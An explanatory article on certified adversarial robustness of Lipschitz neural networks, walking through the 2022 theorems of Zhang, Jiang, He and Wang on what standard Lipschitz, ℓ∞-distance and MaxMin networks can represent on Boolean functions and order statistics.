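# Lipschitz networks and certified robustness: the Boolean function results of Liwei Wang and colleagues

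## Certified robustness and Lipschitz networks before the 2022 paper

Certified robustness is the study of classifiers with a proof that, for a given input, no change below a stated size can alter the prediction. One way to get the proof is to build a Lipschitz network, a neural network whose output cannot change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved that Lipschitz networks built in the usual way cannot represent even AND and OR with a useful safety margin when an attacker may change every input coordinate a little. AND and OR are Boolean functions, which take d inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1.

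Bohang Zhang, Du Jiang, Di He and Liwei Wang, all at Peking University, wrote the 2022 paper. Wang, of the university's School of Artificial Intelligence and Center for Data Science, was the corresponding author. He and Zhang had also co-written the two earlier papers that led to the question they set out to answer in this one. Zhang was first author of all three.

### Attacks and proofs

In 2013 two research groups independently found that small, deliberate changes to an input can flip a classifier's answer, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*. An attacker takes a correctly classified photograph and adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the network then assigns the photograph to a wrong class, often with high confidence. Random noise of the same size rarely does this, so the attacker has to search for the pattern, but the search takes little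 computation.

The ℓ∞ norm measures how faint a perturbation δ is by its largest entry in absolute value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε can change every coordinate at once, but none by more than ε. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The choice of norm matters a great deal in high dimension. If all 784 pixels in an image from MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) change by 0.1, the perturbation has Euclidean length 2.8 but ℓ∞ size only 0.1.

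The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. Researchers then test the network with a fresh attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. Even if PGD fails, a better search may still find a perturbation that works, and stronger attacks have broken many published defences. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, concluded that the burden of proof now lay with the defender.

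A certificate guarantees that a network's prediction stays the same under every perturbation up to a stated radius, including those no attack has tried. Computing the exact radius at which an ordinary network's prediction first changes is NP-hard, so practical methods compute a lower bound, called the certified radius. Because a stable prediction can still be wrong, the usual score is certified accuracy at ε, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least ε.

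### A radius from two scores

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. If L is at most 1, the function is 1-Lipschitz, meaning its output never changes by more than its input does. Here both changes are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, so if no input coordinate changes by more than ε, no output score does either.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image a score of 0.9 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin, which is the gap between the two largest scores, is 0.6. A perturbation smaller than 0.3 changes each score by less than 0.3, so the cat score stays above 0.6, the other scores stay below 0.6, and the prediction is still "cat". The certified radius is 0.3, half the margin, because in the worst case the two largest scores move towards each other by equal amounts. Zhang and colleagues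 also show that this is the best possible guarantee if one knows only the network's Lipschitz constant.

For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the radius is the margin divided by 2L. Rescaling the scores therefore doesn't increase the radius, as Bohang Zhang (2022) pointed out in a December 2022 talk, also titled *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. Multiplying all scores by ten, for example, multiplies both the margin and L by ten. Computing the certificate takes one ordinary run of the network. The hard part is getting large margins from a network whose constant is 1.

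### Stacking the layers

The usual method is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz. A unit in an ordinary network computes σ(w·x + b), a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, passed through an activation function σ such as ReLU, which returns max(z, 0). If each input changes by at most ε, the weighted sum changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the bias doesn't affect this change. So if the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most 1, the weighted sum changes by at most ε, and an activation whose slope never exceeds 1 in size cannot increase that change.

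Since this holds for every unit in the layer, the layer's output changes by at most ε in the ℓ∞ norm. That output is the next layer's input, so the same argument applies to each later layer, up to the final scores. This is a case of a general rule that the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in turn is at most the product of their Lipschitz constants, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

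The 2022 paper uses the term "standard Lipschitz network" for a network with norm-bounded affine layers and 1-Lipschitz activations applied to one unit at a time.

### The rival methods

Bound propagation was one of two competitors to Lipschitz networks. It starts from a conventional network and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's value under any allowed perturbation. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps a lower and an upper bound per unit. IBP takes little computation, but its bounds are loose. Related methods such as CROWN-IBP add linear bounds to tighten them, which takes more computation.

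Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. It works with any base classifier and did very well against Euclidean perturbations, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and can take around 100,000 noisy copies per image. Under ℓ∞, the radius it can usefully certify also shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of inputs d grows. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072, which puts the radius at about 0.018, or between 4 and 5 brightness steps, up to a constant factor. Consistent with this, smoothing at the time certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, better than its competitors, but only about 25% at 8/255. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes the certified ℓ∞ radii as inherently small.

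### The absolute value problem

Huster and colleagues asked how much robustness the data would allow in principle. For 95% of images, the nearest image of a different class was at least 0.98 away in the ℓ∞ norm on MNIST and 0.392 away on CIFAR-10. A suitable Lipschitz function could therefore certify those images up to half the distance, about 0.49 and 0.2. They acknowledged that the function they used to prove this would probably generalise badly to new images. But the networks they trained fell far short even on the training images, and penalising the weight norms more heavily reduced accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the certified region. This looked like underfitting, as if the networks could not express the functions required.

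Multiplying layer norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant of even a very small network. The absolute value |x| is 1-Lipschitz, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The output unit has two weights of 1, which add up to 2, so multiplying the layer norms gives a bound of 2. The certified radius is therefore half what the true constant of 1 would give.

No other choice of weights does better. They prove this by adding up all the changes in the slope of the network's output along a line, plus the size of the slope at the two far ends. For a ReLU network whose layer norms multiply to k, this total is at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. Functions that oscillate are harder to approximate. For example, sin(x) is also 1-Lipschitz, but no finite k is enough to approximate it arbitrarily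 well.

### GroupSort and MaxMin

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, attributed the problem to the activation function. The gradient of a network's output with respect to its input is a product of contributions from each layer, and in a 1-Lipschitz network no layer can make it larger. If the network is to compute a function with slope 1 almost everywhere, such as |x|, no layer can make the gradient smaller either. ReLU makes it smaller because its slope is 0 for negative inputs. They proved that if the weights are bounded in the Euclidean sense and the activations are monotonic and act on one unit at a time, any function the network computes with gradient norm 1 almost everywhere is linear.

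Their remedy was GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges values, so it does not change the size of the gradient. It also gives the network direct access to order statistics, the k-th largest entries of a vector, such as the maximum and minimum. With groups of two, the activation is called MaxMin, and it turns (1, 4, 3, 2, 5, 6) into (4, 1, 3, 2, 6, 5). MaxMin takes little compute. Anil and colleagues proved that networks using it, with suitably bounded weights, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy.

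One of their own experiments suggested a limitation of MaxMin. They trained three-layer networks to reproduce a cone in 512 dimensions, a task where a perfect fit scores 1. ReLU reached 0.46 and MaxMin 0.72, while sorting the entire layer reached 1.00. With seven layers, MaxMin reached 0.88. Full sorting did better than they expected, but it takes a lot of computation and is often harder to train.

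On real images from MNIST, with ε = 0.3, a MaxMin network had 97% clean accuracy, 34% accuracy under attack and 2% certified accuracy. The last two figures are probably rough, since Zhang and his co-authors later took them from Anil and colleagues' plots, but their order of magnitude is not in doubt. IBP reached 91.79% certified accuracy in the same setting. Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack, so even a perfect proof method would have certified at most about a third of the images for the MaxMin network, and a weak certificate alone cannot explain its poor result.

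The gradient explanation was also incomplete. A non-monotonic activation, such as the absolute value, also preserves gradients while acting on one unit at a time, so the theorem left open whether a standard Lipschitz network with a better activation might suffice. The 2022 paper rejects the explanation as insufficient.

### The ℓ∞-distance net

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, dropped the weighted sum altogether. Each unit in their network stores a vector w of the same length as its input x and outputs

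‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between x and w in any single coordinate, plus a bias. Nothing multiplies the inputs, and the unit needs no activation function because the distance is already non-linear. If x moves by ε, its distance to a fixed point changes by at most ε, so every unit is 1-Lipschitz whatever values w and b take. A network of such units, an ℓ∞-distance net, is then 1-Lipschitz without any constraint on its parameters. The trick is special to ℓ∞: a layer of units that measure Euclidean distance is not 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm. The paper also proves that these nets can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region, with layers at most two units wider than the input.

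These networks were hard to train because only the coordinate with the largest difference affects a unit's output. Almost every entry of the gradient is therefore zero, and plain gradient descent changed fewer than 1% of the parameters in one pass through the data. The workaround was to start with a smoother distance, the ℓp norm with p = 8, raise p gradually to 1,000, and switch to the true ℓ∞ distance for the last few passes.

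The headline scores were 93.09% certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 35.42% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both records at the time. They came from a hybrid that put a small conventional network on top of the distance net and needed IBP for certification. The distance net alone reached 92.64% and 33.30%, roughly level with the best bound-propagation results, so it was reasonable to question whether the new unit contributed much.

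*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, ICLR 2022) attributed the nets' limitations to their training rather than to the ℓ∞-distance unit. The original hinge loss rewarded margins up to a chosen threshold, yet only 1.62% of the training images had a margin above it at the end of training. The paper traced this to the smoothing trick, which trains with ℓp-distance units and gradually increases p. Under ℓ∞, a layer of these units with d inputs can have a Lipschitz constant as large as d^(1/p), and for the paper's six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, the bound for the whole network was about 568. A large margin early in training therefore guaranteed little robustness, and once p had grown, sparse gradients made it hard for training to recover.

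The new loss starts with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which keeps increasing margins without any threshold. The weight on cross-entropy falls to zero as p rises, leaving a hinge loss that is clipped to exclude misclassified images and widens the margins of correctly classified ones. With the same architecture, the plain net's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%.

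| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin network (2019) | 2.0% | – |
| IBP, original training (2018) | 91.79% | 29.19% |
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | 92.98% | 33.38% |
| IBP, improved training (2021) | 93.10% | 34.97% |
| ℓ∞-distance net, plain (2021) | 92.64% | 33.30% |
| ℓ∞-distance net, hybrid (2021) | 93.09% | 35.42% |
| ℓ∞-distance net, new loss (2022) | 93.20% | 40.06% |

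These are certified accuracies as they stood in early 2022. On MNIST the leaders were practically tied, since a tenth of a point is ten test images. The lead of about five points on CIFAR-10 was meaningful, but it depended on the radius. At 2/255 the distance net certified 54.12%, behind both randomized smoothing and COLT. COLT reached 60.5%, but it certified its networks with a mixed-integer linear programming solver, which is far slower.

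The theory of the time could not explain why ℓ∞-distance nets, whose units only compute the input's distance from a stored vector, reached 93% on MNIST when MaxMin networks, which are built from weighted sums, reached 2%. Both architectures can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Both also preserve the gradient, since MaxMin only sorts its inputs and the output of an ℓ∞-distance unit follows one input coordinate at a time with slope 1 or −1. The two architectures were therefore equally good by both of the standards that theorists had proposed.

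## What standard Lipschitz networks cannot represent

Zhang and colleagues looked for the explanation in Boolean datasets, which are simple enough to work out the best possible certified radius by hand. Each input is a list of d zeros and ones, and its label is a Boolean function of that list. Two different inputs differ by exactly 1 in every coordinate where they disagree, so the ℓ∞ distance between them is always 1, however many coordinates that is.

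A nearest-neighbour classifier is as robust as possible on every Boolean dataset, in any number of dimensions (Proposition 3.2 of the paper). The score of each class is minus the distance from the input to the closest example of that class. These scores are 1-Lipschitz because the distance to a fixed point is 1-Lipschitz, and so is the smallest of several such distances. At any example in the dataset, the correct class scores 0 and the other class −1, so the margin is 1 and the certified radius is 1/2. No classifier can guarantee a larger radius at every example, because the midpoint of two examples with different labels is within 1/2 of both.

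### A bound that shrinks with dimension

A Boolean function is symmetric if reordering the inputs never changes its value, so it depends only on how many inputs are 1. OR returns 1 if at least one input is 1, and AND returns 1 only if all d inputs are 1. Majority returns 1 if at least half of the inputs are 1, and parity (also called XOR) returns 1 if an odd number of them are.

Theorem 3.5 shows that for every non-constant symmetric Boolean function, there is a dataset labelled by that function on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify all the examples at a radius above 1/(2d). This holds for any width, depth and 1-Lipschitz activation.

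OR with four inputs shows why. Consider five examples, which are the zero vector, with label 0, and the four unit vectors (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1), with label 1. The zero vector differs from each unit vector by 1 in a single coordinate, and that coordinate is different for each unit vector. The absolute differences over these four pairs therefore add up to (1,1,1,1), whose largest entry is 1.

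In a first-layer unit with weights w₁ to w₄, the weighted sum changes by w₁ in the first pair, w₂ in the second, and so on. The sizes of these changes add up to |w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + |w₄|, which is at most 1 because of the limit on the weights. A 1-Lipschitz activation cannot enlarge any of them, so the changes in the unit's output also total at most 1. The output can change by 1 in one pair or by 1/4 in each, but it cannot change by 1 in all four.

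A unit in the second layer receives inputs that each change by at most 1 in total. It weights them with numbers whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so its own total change is again at most 1. The same step works for every later layer. In general form (Lemma B.4 and Corollary B.5 in the paper), for any list of input pairs u⁽ⁱ⁾ and v⁽ⁱ⁾ and any standard Lipschitz network f,

‖Σᵢ |f(u⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(v⁽ⁱ⁾)|‖∞ ≤ ‖Σᵢ |u⁽ⁱ⁾ − v⁽ⁱ⁾|‖∞.

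For OR, this means that each of the two final scores changes by at most 1 in total over the four pairs. The two scores together change by at most 2, so in at least one pair their combined change is at most 1/2. If the network classifies both inputs in that pair correctly, the class-1 score minus the class-0 score goes from negative to positive, and the size of this change is the sum of the two margins. The sum is therefore at most 1/2, so one of the margins is at most 1/4. The certified radius at that input is at most 1/8, which is 1/(2d) for d = 4.

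This limit comes from the affine layers, where each unit divides a total weight of 1 among its inputs. The 1-Lipschitz condition alone allows a change of 1 in every pair, or 4 in total, and the maximum of the four inputs changes by that much.

For other symmetric functions, the proof uses two neighbouring counts at which the output differs. It takes every pair of inputs, one with each count, that differ in a single coordinate. By symmetry, each coordinate changes in 1/d of the pairs, and the rest of the proof is the same. Majority on four inputs switches between counts of 1 and 2, which gives 12 pairs, and each coordinate changes in three of them. The five examples above also work for parity, which agrees with OR on them.

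### How tight the bound is, and what it means for real data

The bound is the best possible. Proposition B.8 gives a one-layer network that certifies 1/(2d) on any dataset labelled by a symmetric function. The network averages its inputs, which turns a count of k into k/d, and then applies a zigzag activation that is 1/(2d) where the label is 1 and −1/(2d) where it is 0. Neighbouring averages are 1/d apart, exactly the distance an activation with slope 1 needs to move between these values. The second score is the negative of the first, so the margin is 1/d at every data point. Since one layer already reaches the limit, a larger standard network cannot certify a larger radius on the datasets in the theorem.

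For AND and OR, those datasets have only d + 1 examples. For majority, they grow exponentially, and the proof uses 352,716 examples for 20 inputs. Corollary B.10 shows that d + 1 examples are always enough for a bound of 1/d, which is twice as large. For majority on 20 inputs, 11 examples limit the certified radius to 1/20. They are an input with ten 1s and the ten inputs obtained by changing one of those 1s to 0.

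With 784 inputs, as in MNIST, the bound 1/(2d) is about 0.0006, or roughly a sixth of one brightness step. The nearest-neighbour classifier still certifies a radius of 0.5. These figures illustrate how the bound scales and were not measured on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues found it unsurprising that standard Lipschitz networks do badly on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. In the December 2022 talk, Bohang Zhang presented the theorem as the explanation for this poor performance.

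That is plausible, but the proof does not establish it. The proof relies on examples from opposite classes that differ in a single coordinate, whereas a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8 differ in many pixels. When many coordinates change at once, the totals are larger and the limit is looser. The theorem also concerns certifying every example in a dataset, which is stricter than achieving high certified accuracy. For example, on the OR examples, a network that always answers 1 is right on d of the d + 1 inputs, and no perturbation can change its answer.

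### Maximum, minimum and the other order statistics

Standard Lipschitz networks cannot closely approximate the nearest-neighbour scores, which are 1-Lipschitz, because a close approximation would have nearly the same margins. The paper then identifies much simpler 1-Lipschitz functions that these networks also cannot approximate closely. Some symmetric Boolean functions are also monotonic, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. These are the threshold functions, which return 1 if at least k inputs are 1. On zeros and ones, a threshold function equals the k-th largest input, so each order statistic extends a threshold function to real-valued inputs. For example, the maximum extends OR and the minimum extends AND.

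Every order statistic is 1-Lipschitz. Yet by Theorem 3.6, for d ≥ 2 and any k, every standard Lipschitz network with a single output misses the k-th largest input by at least

1/2 − 1/(2d)

somewhere on the unit cube, where all inputs lie between 0 and 1. The proof uses the same pairs. In at least one pair the network's output changes by no more than 1/d, while the order statistic changes by 1. The errors at the two ends therefore add up to at least 1 − 1/d, and one of them is at least half of that.

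| Inputs, d | Upper limit on certified radius | Lower limit on worst error for an order statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| 784 | 0.0006 | 0.4994 |

A network that always outputs 1/2 has a worst error of 0.5, so with many inputs a standard Lipschitz network can hardly improve on a constant. This limit is also exact, because the linear function 1/2 + (x₁ + … + x_d − k + 1/2)/d attains it. The standard Lipschitz network with the smallest worst error on this task therefore needs no activation function.

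The paper also proves that the error is at least 1/20 throughout a cube with sides of at least 1/10, so the failure is not confined to isolated points. But a cube with sides of 1/10 fills only 10⁻ᵈ of the unit cube, and the average error can still be very small. If the 784 inputs are drawn uniformly at random, for example, their maximum is nearly always close to 1, so a constant output of 1 is close to correct on average. The theorem matters for certification because certification concerns the worst case.

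### Activation or affine layer?

Anil and colleagues had traced the weakness of these networks to activations that shrink the gradient, which suggested looking for a better activation. In *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks*, Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues (2022) let each unit learn its own piecewise-linear activation. They proved that with three linear pieces per activation, these networks can approximate any function that networks with the same weight limits can approximate using other 1-Lipschitz activations that act on one unit at a time.

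Neumayer and colleagues prove that any 1-Lipschitz piecewise-linear function of one variable can be broken down into a chain of functions with at most three pieces each. Networks with a suitable activation can therefore represent all such functions. For example, applying |x| − 1/2, then |x| − 1/4, then |x| − 1/8 and so on gives a sawtooth whose number of pieces doubles at each step. ReLU networks with the same weight limits cannot produce this sawtooth at any depth. Neumayer and colleagues left open whether a suitable activation is also enough for functions of several variables.

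Theorem 3.6 shows that standard Lipschitz networks cannot represent every 1-Lipschitz function under the ℓ∞ norm, even with two inputs. The result holds for all 1-Lipschitz activations that act on one unit at a time, including the gradient-preserving absolute value. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute this limitation to the norm-bounded affine layer.

The maximum of two inputs shows where the loss occurs. It can be written as

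max(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + |x₁ − x₂|/2.

A first layer can compute both terms, since each needs two weights of size 1/2, and taking the absolute value doesn't reduce the size of the slope. The next layer has to add the two terms with weights 1 and 1, but the sizes of its weights can total at most 1. The best it can do is halve both weights, which gives half the maximum. Adding a bias of 1/4 reduces the worst error on the unit square to 1/4, which is the lower limit for d = 2.

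The search for better activations continued with *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), which examined whether a universal activation exists, one that lets a 1-Lipschitz network express every 1-Lipschitz piecewise-linear function. Under ℓ∞, no activation that acts on one unit at a time can be universal, because the maximum of two inputs is a 1-Lipschitz piecewise-linear function that networks with such activations cannot represent.

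A later result for the Euclidean norm also suggests that the design of the layer matters. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, kept ReLU, the activation that cannot even reproduce |x| in an ordinary norm-bounded network. They changed the layer instead, to a residual layer that subtracts a correction from its own input:

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b).

With suitable limits on τ and W, this layer is 1-Lipschitz, and a single layer can replace two of its inputs with their maximum and minimum. Murari and colleagues proved that networks of these layers, with suitable affine maps added, can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

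### Certified radius and true radius

These results seem to conflict with *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021), which argues that 1-Lipschitz networks can classify as well as unconstrained ones. Dividing any trained network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing which class scores highest, so every prediction stays the same. The accuracy is therefore unchanged, as is each input's true radius, the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes.

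To demonstrate this flexibility, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with randomly assigned labels. They attributed the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks partly to the loss function. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, but a 1-Lipschitz network's margins are limited. At the default setting, minimizing this loss can widen the margins on some examples at the expense of accuracy on harder ones. With a better setting, a small network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

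Their networks used MaxMin, but the rescaling also works for standard Lipschitz networks. Dividing each layer's weights by that layer's norm and shrinking the biases to match only rescales a ReLU network's final scores. A standard Lipschitz network can therefore have any decision boundary that an ordinary ReLU network can, including an ideal one for AND with 784 inputs.

AND with two inputs shows how both claims can be true (this example was worked out here, not taken from either paper). Suppose a classifier predicts 1 if the smaller input is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. At (1,1), an attacker must lower one input by 1/2 to change the prediction. At (0,1) or (1,0), the attacker must raise the zero by 1/2, and at (0,0), the attacker must raise both zeros by 1/2. The true radius is therefore 1/2 at all four points, which is the best possible.

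A standard Lipschitz network can produce exactly this boundary. The minimum is the same sum as the maximum with a minus sign in the middle, and the limit on the weights again forces the network to halve it. The result is

f(x) = (min(x₁, x₂) − 1/2)/2,

with f as the score for class 1 and −f as the score for class 0. At (1,1) f is 1/4, and at the other three points it is −1/4. The margin is 1/2 everywhere, so the certified radius is 1/4. This is exactly the limit in Theorem 3.5 for d = 2, and half the true radius.

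The certified radius is half the true radius because f changes only half as fast as the minimum does. The true Lipschitz constant of f is 1/2, which would be enough to certify the full radius, but the layer norms guarantee only a constant of 1. Doubling f would break the limit on the weights. With more inputs, the network can take the minimum of each pair, then of each pair of results, and so on, but the certified radius halves at each level. For 1,024 inputs, this takes ten levels, and the certified radius falls to about 0.0005, again the theorem's limit, while the true radius is still 1/2.

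So Theorem 3.5 limits what the margin certificate can prove about a standard Lipschitz network, not how robust the network's decision boundary is. Brau and colleagues note more generally that the certificate underestimates the true radius wherever the score grows more slowly than the distance to the boundary.

Leino (2023) proved in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that this loss is never inherent in the boundary, because any boundary that comes from a Lipschitz function also comes from one whose margin certificate is exact. For AND, the scores min(x₁, x₂) − 1/2 and its negative are both 1-Lipschitz and certify a radius of 1/2 at all four points, but a standard Lipschitz network cannot compute them.

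Leino also found that piecewise-linear networks cannot certify some robust inputs near sharp corners under the Euclidean norm, because the points at a fixed Euclidean distance from a corner form a curve, which these networks cannot match exactly. AND avoids this problem under ℓ∞, because the points at a fixed ℓ∞ distance from its boundary also form a sharp corner.

An exact verifier could close the gap between certified and true radius for the AND network, but Lipschitz networks are meant to make such computationally heavy verification unnecessary. The gap also affects training. A hinge loss with a target certified radius of 0.3 requires a margin of 0.6, which no standard Lipschitz network can reach on all four AND examples, so the loss keeps penalising a network whose decision boundary is already perfect.

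## Which networks escape the limit, and at what depth

An ℓ∞-distance unit has no weights to divide among its inputs, and that is how it escapes the limit on standard Lipschitz networks. If every entry of its stored vector is −c and its bias is −c, the unit outputs

max |xᵢ + c| − c,

which is the largest input as long as no input is below −c. On the unit cube, c = 0 is enough. Over the four pairs of OR examples this output changes by 1 every time, or 4 in total, while a standard unit's output can change by only 1 in total.

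### Two layers of distance units

Zhang and colleagues show that a single distance unit can also compute any OR of inputs and negated inputs. The stored entry is −1 for an unnegated input, 2 for a negated input and 1/2 for an ignored input, and the bias is −1. For "x₁ or not x₂", with a third input ignored, the stored vector is (−1, 2, 1/2). The statement is false only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The three distances are then 1, 1 and at most 1/2, so the unit outputs 1 − 1 = 0. Changing x₁ to 1 or x₂ to 0 raises that input's distance to 2 and the output to 1.

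A second layer extends this to every Boolean function. Any such function is an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each input vector on which the function returns 1. Each AND is the negation of an OR. For example, "x₁ and not x₂" is true exactly when "not x₁ or x₂" is false. The first layer computes these ORs, and a unit in the second layer negates them and takes the OR of the results. For parity on two inputs, the first layer computes "not x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ or not x₂", and a second-layer unit with stored vector (2, 2) and bias −1 returns 1 if either is 0.

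This is half of Theorem 3.8. If the network has one output for the function and another for its negation, the margin is 1 at every Boolean input and the certified radius is 1/2, which is the best possible.

The other half of the theorem covers order statistics on a bounded region. To find the k-th largest input, take the smallest input in every group of k inputs, then take the largest of these. For the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the three pairs have minima 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and the largest of these is the median, 0.5. A minimum is a maximum with the signs reversed, and a distance unit reverses the sign of an input if the stored entry is a large positive number. One layer can therefore find the minimum of each group, and the next can take the maximum of those minima.

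The same trick gives a two-layer distance net that computes the nearest-neighbour scores on any bounded dataset. Each first-layer unit outputs the distance from the input to one example, and each second-layer unit outputs minus the smallest of these distances for one class.

These constructions can be extremely wide. For the median of d inputs, the construction uses one first-layer unit for every group of about d/2 inputs, which is 252 units for 10 inputs and more than 10²³⁴ for 784. From 15 inputs on, it is wider than the distance nets that Zhang and colleagues trained, which had 5,120 units per layer. Parity on 10 inputs uses 512 ANDs, one for each input vector with an odd number of 1s. A deeper distance net can compute the median with only a polynomial number of units by sorting its inputs step by step. Theorem 3.8 therefore shows that two layers are enough in principle, but it does not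 show that a two-layer net of practical size can represent these functions.

### Why MaxMin needs depth

GroupSort has a similar result if each group has at least d units, because a single sort then yields every order statistic. But in practice people use MaxMin, which sorts only pairs.

A MaxMin unit outputs the larger or the smaller of two weighted sums, so its output changes by at most the combined change in the two sums. Over the OR pairs, each sum changes by at most 1 in total, so the unit's output changes by at most 2. The maximum of x₁ and x₂ reaches this limit because it changes by 1 in two of the pairs. A second MaxMin layer can double the total again, to 4, by taking the maximum of two such maxima.

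A network with M layers has M − 1 MaxMin activations, because the last layer is a plain weighted sum, and the total is therefore at most 2^(M−1). Spread over d pairs, this leaves at least one pair in which the output changes by no more than 2^(M−1)/d. Theorem 3.9 concludes that the network misses every order statistic by at least

1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d

somewhere on the unit cube, however wide it is. The same argument with two output scores limits the certified radius on the OR examples to 2^(M−2)/d. For d = 784, as in MNIST, the limits are as follows.

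| Layers | Upper limit on certified radius for OR | Lower limit on worst error for an order statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 6 | 0.020 | 0.480 |
| 8 | 0.082 | 0.418 |
| 10 | 0.327 | 0.173 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0 for the maximum |

Eleven layers are enough to compute the maximum of 784 inputs because a knockout tournament among them takes ten rounds, and the network needs one final layer. Other order statistics also need a depth proportional only to log d. Zhang and colleagues prove this with sorting networks, which sort a list by comparing pairs of entries and swapping those that are out of order. A pair of MaxMin units performs each comparison.

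According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work used MaxMin networks of no more than four layers, although Anil and colleagues trained seven-layer ones on their synthetic cones. At four layers, the certified radius on the OR examples is at most 0.005. The usual MNIST test uses a radius of 0.3, which requires at least ten layers. Zhang and colleagues think MaxMin's 2% certified accuracy on MNIST matches their theory.

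It does match, but the theorem limits only the margins, as with standard Lipschitz networks. It doesn't directly explain the 34% accuracy under attack, unless training for unreachable margins also moved the decision boundary to a worse place. A ten-layer MaxMin network trained on MNIST would be a good test, but such networks are hard to train, so a poor score would prove little.

### MaxMin networks as circuits

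Order statistics need logarithmic depth, and some Boolean functions need far more. Theorem 3.10 shows that the depth MaxMin networks need to represent every Boolean function of d inputs grows in proportion to d.

Suppose a MaxMin network outputs the correct label, exactly 0 or 1, on every example in a Boolean dataset. Any network that certifies a radius of 1/2 on every example must do this, up to an added constant, because each of its scores must change by 1 between any two examples with different labels.

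Inputs in the dataset are never more than 1 apart, so no unit's value can vary by more than 1 over the dataset, and the final output must vary by exactly 1. A weighted sum whose absolute weights total at most 1 can vary by 1 only if there are two examples between which every unit with a non-zero weight changes by 1. Any one of those units therefore also varies by 1 on its own. For example, (x₁ + x₂)/2 is 0 at (0,0), 1 at (1,1) and 1/2 at (0,1). The proof replaces this sum with x₁ alone, which changes the in-between values to 0 or 1, and shows that the later layers can be adjusted so that the network still fits the data.

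Changing the whole network in this way produces a new network of the same width and depth, in which every weighted sum is a constant or a copy of one earlier unit, possibly with its sign reversed. Each MaxMin pair then computes an AND and an OR of two values or their negations, so the new network is a Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) with at most two inputs per gate.

Such a circuit has at most 2^(M+1) − 1 nodes at depth M, because the output gate takes input from at most two others, those from at most four, and so on. Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that most Boolean functions of d inputs need on the order of 2^d/d gates. There are 2^(2^d) such functions, a number with 309 digits when d = 10, and too few small circuits to compute them all. For most functions, the depth M must therefore be at least d minus a term of order log d. This bound is nearly exact, since d + ⌈log₂ d⌉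 + 1 layers are always enough.

In his December 2022 talk, Bohang Zhang concluded from the proof that if the weights only pick out single units, training has to find very sparse weight matrices in a very deep network.

Shannon's argument is about typical Boolean functions, which have no structure. Familiar ones are much easier to compute. For example, parity on 784 inputs takes about twenty MaxMin layers, two for each round of combining values in pairs. Nothing suggests that telling handwritten digits apart resembles a random Boolean function, so the logarithmic bound in Theorem 3.9 is probably more relevant for real data.

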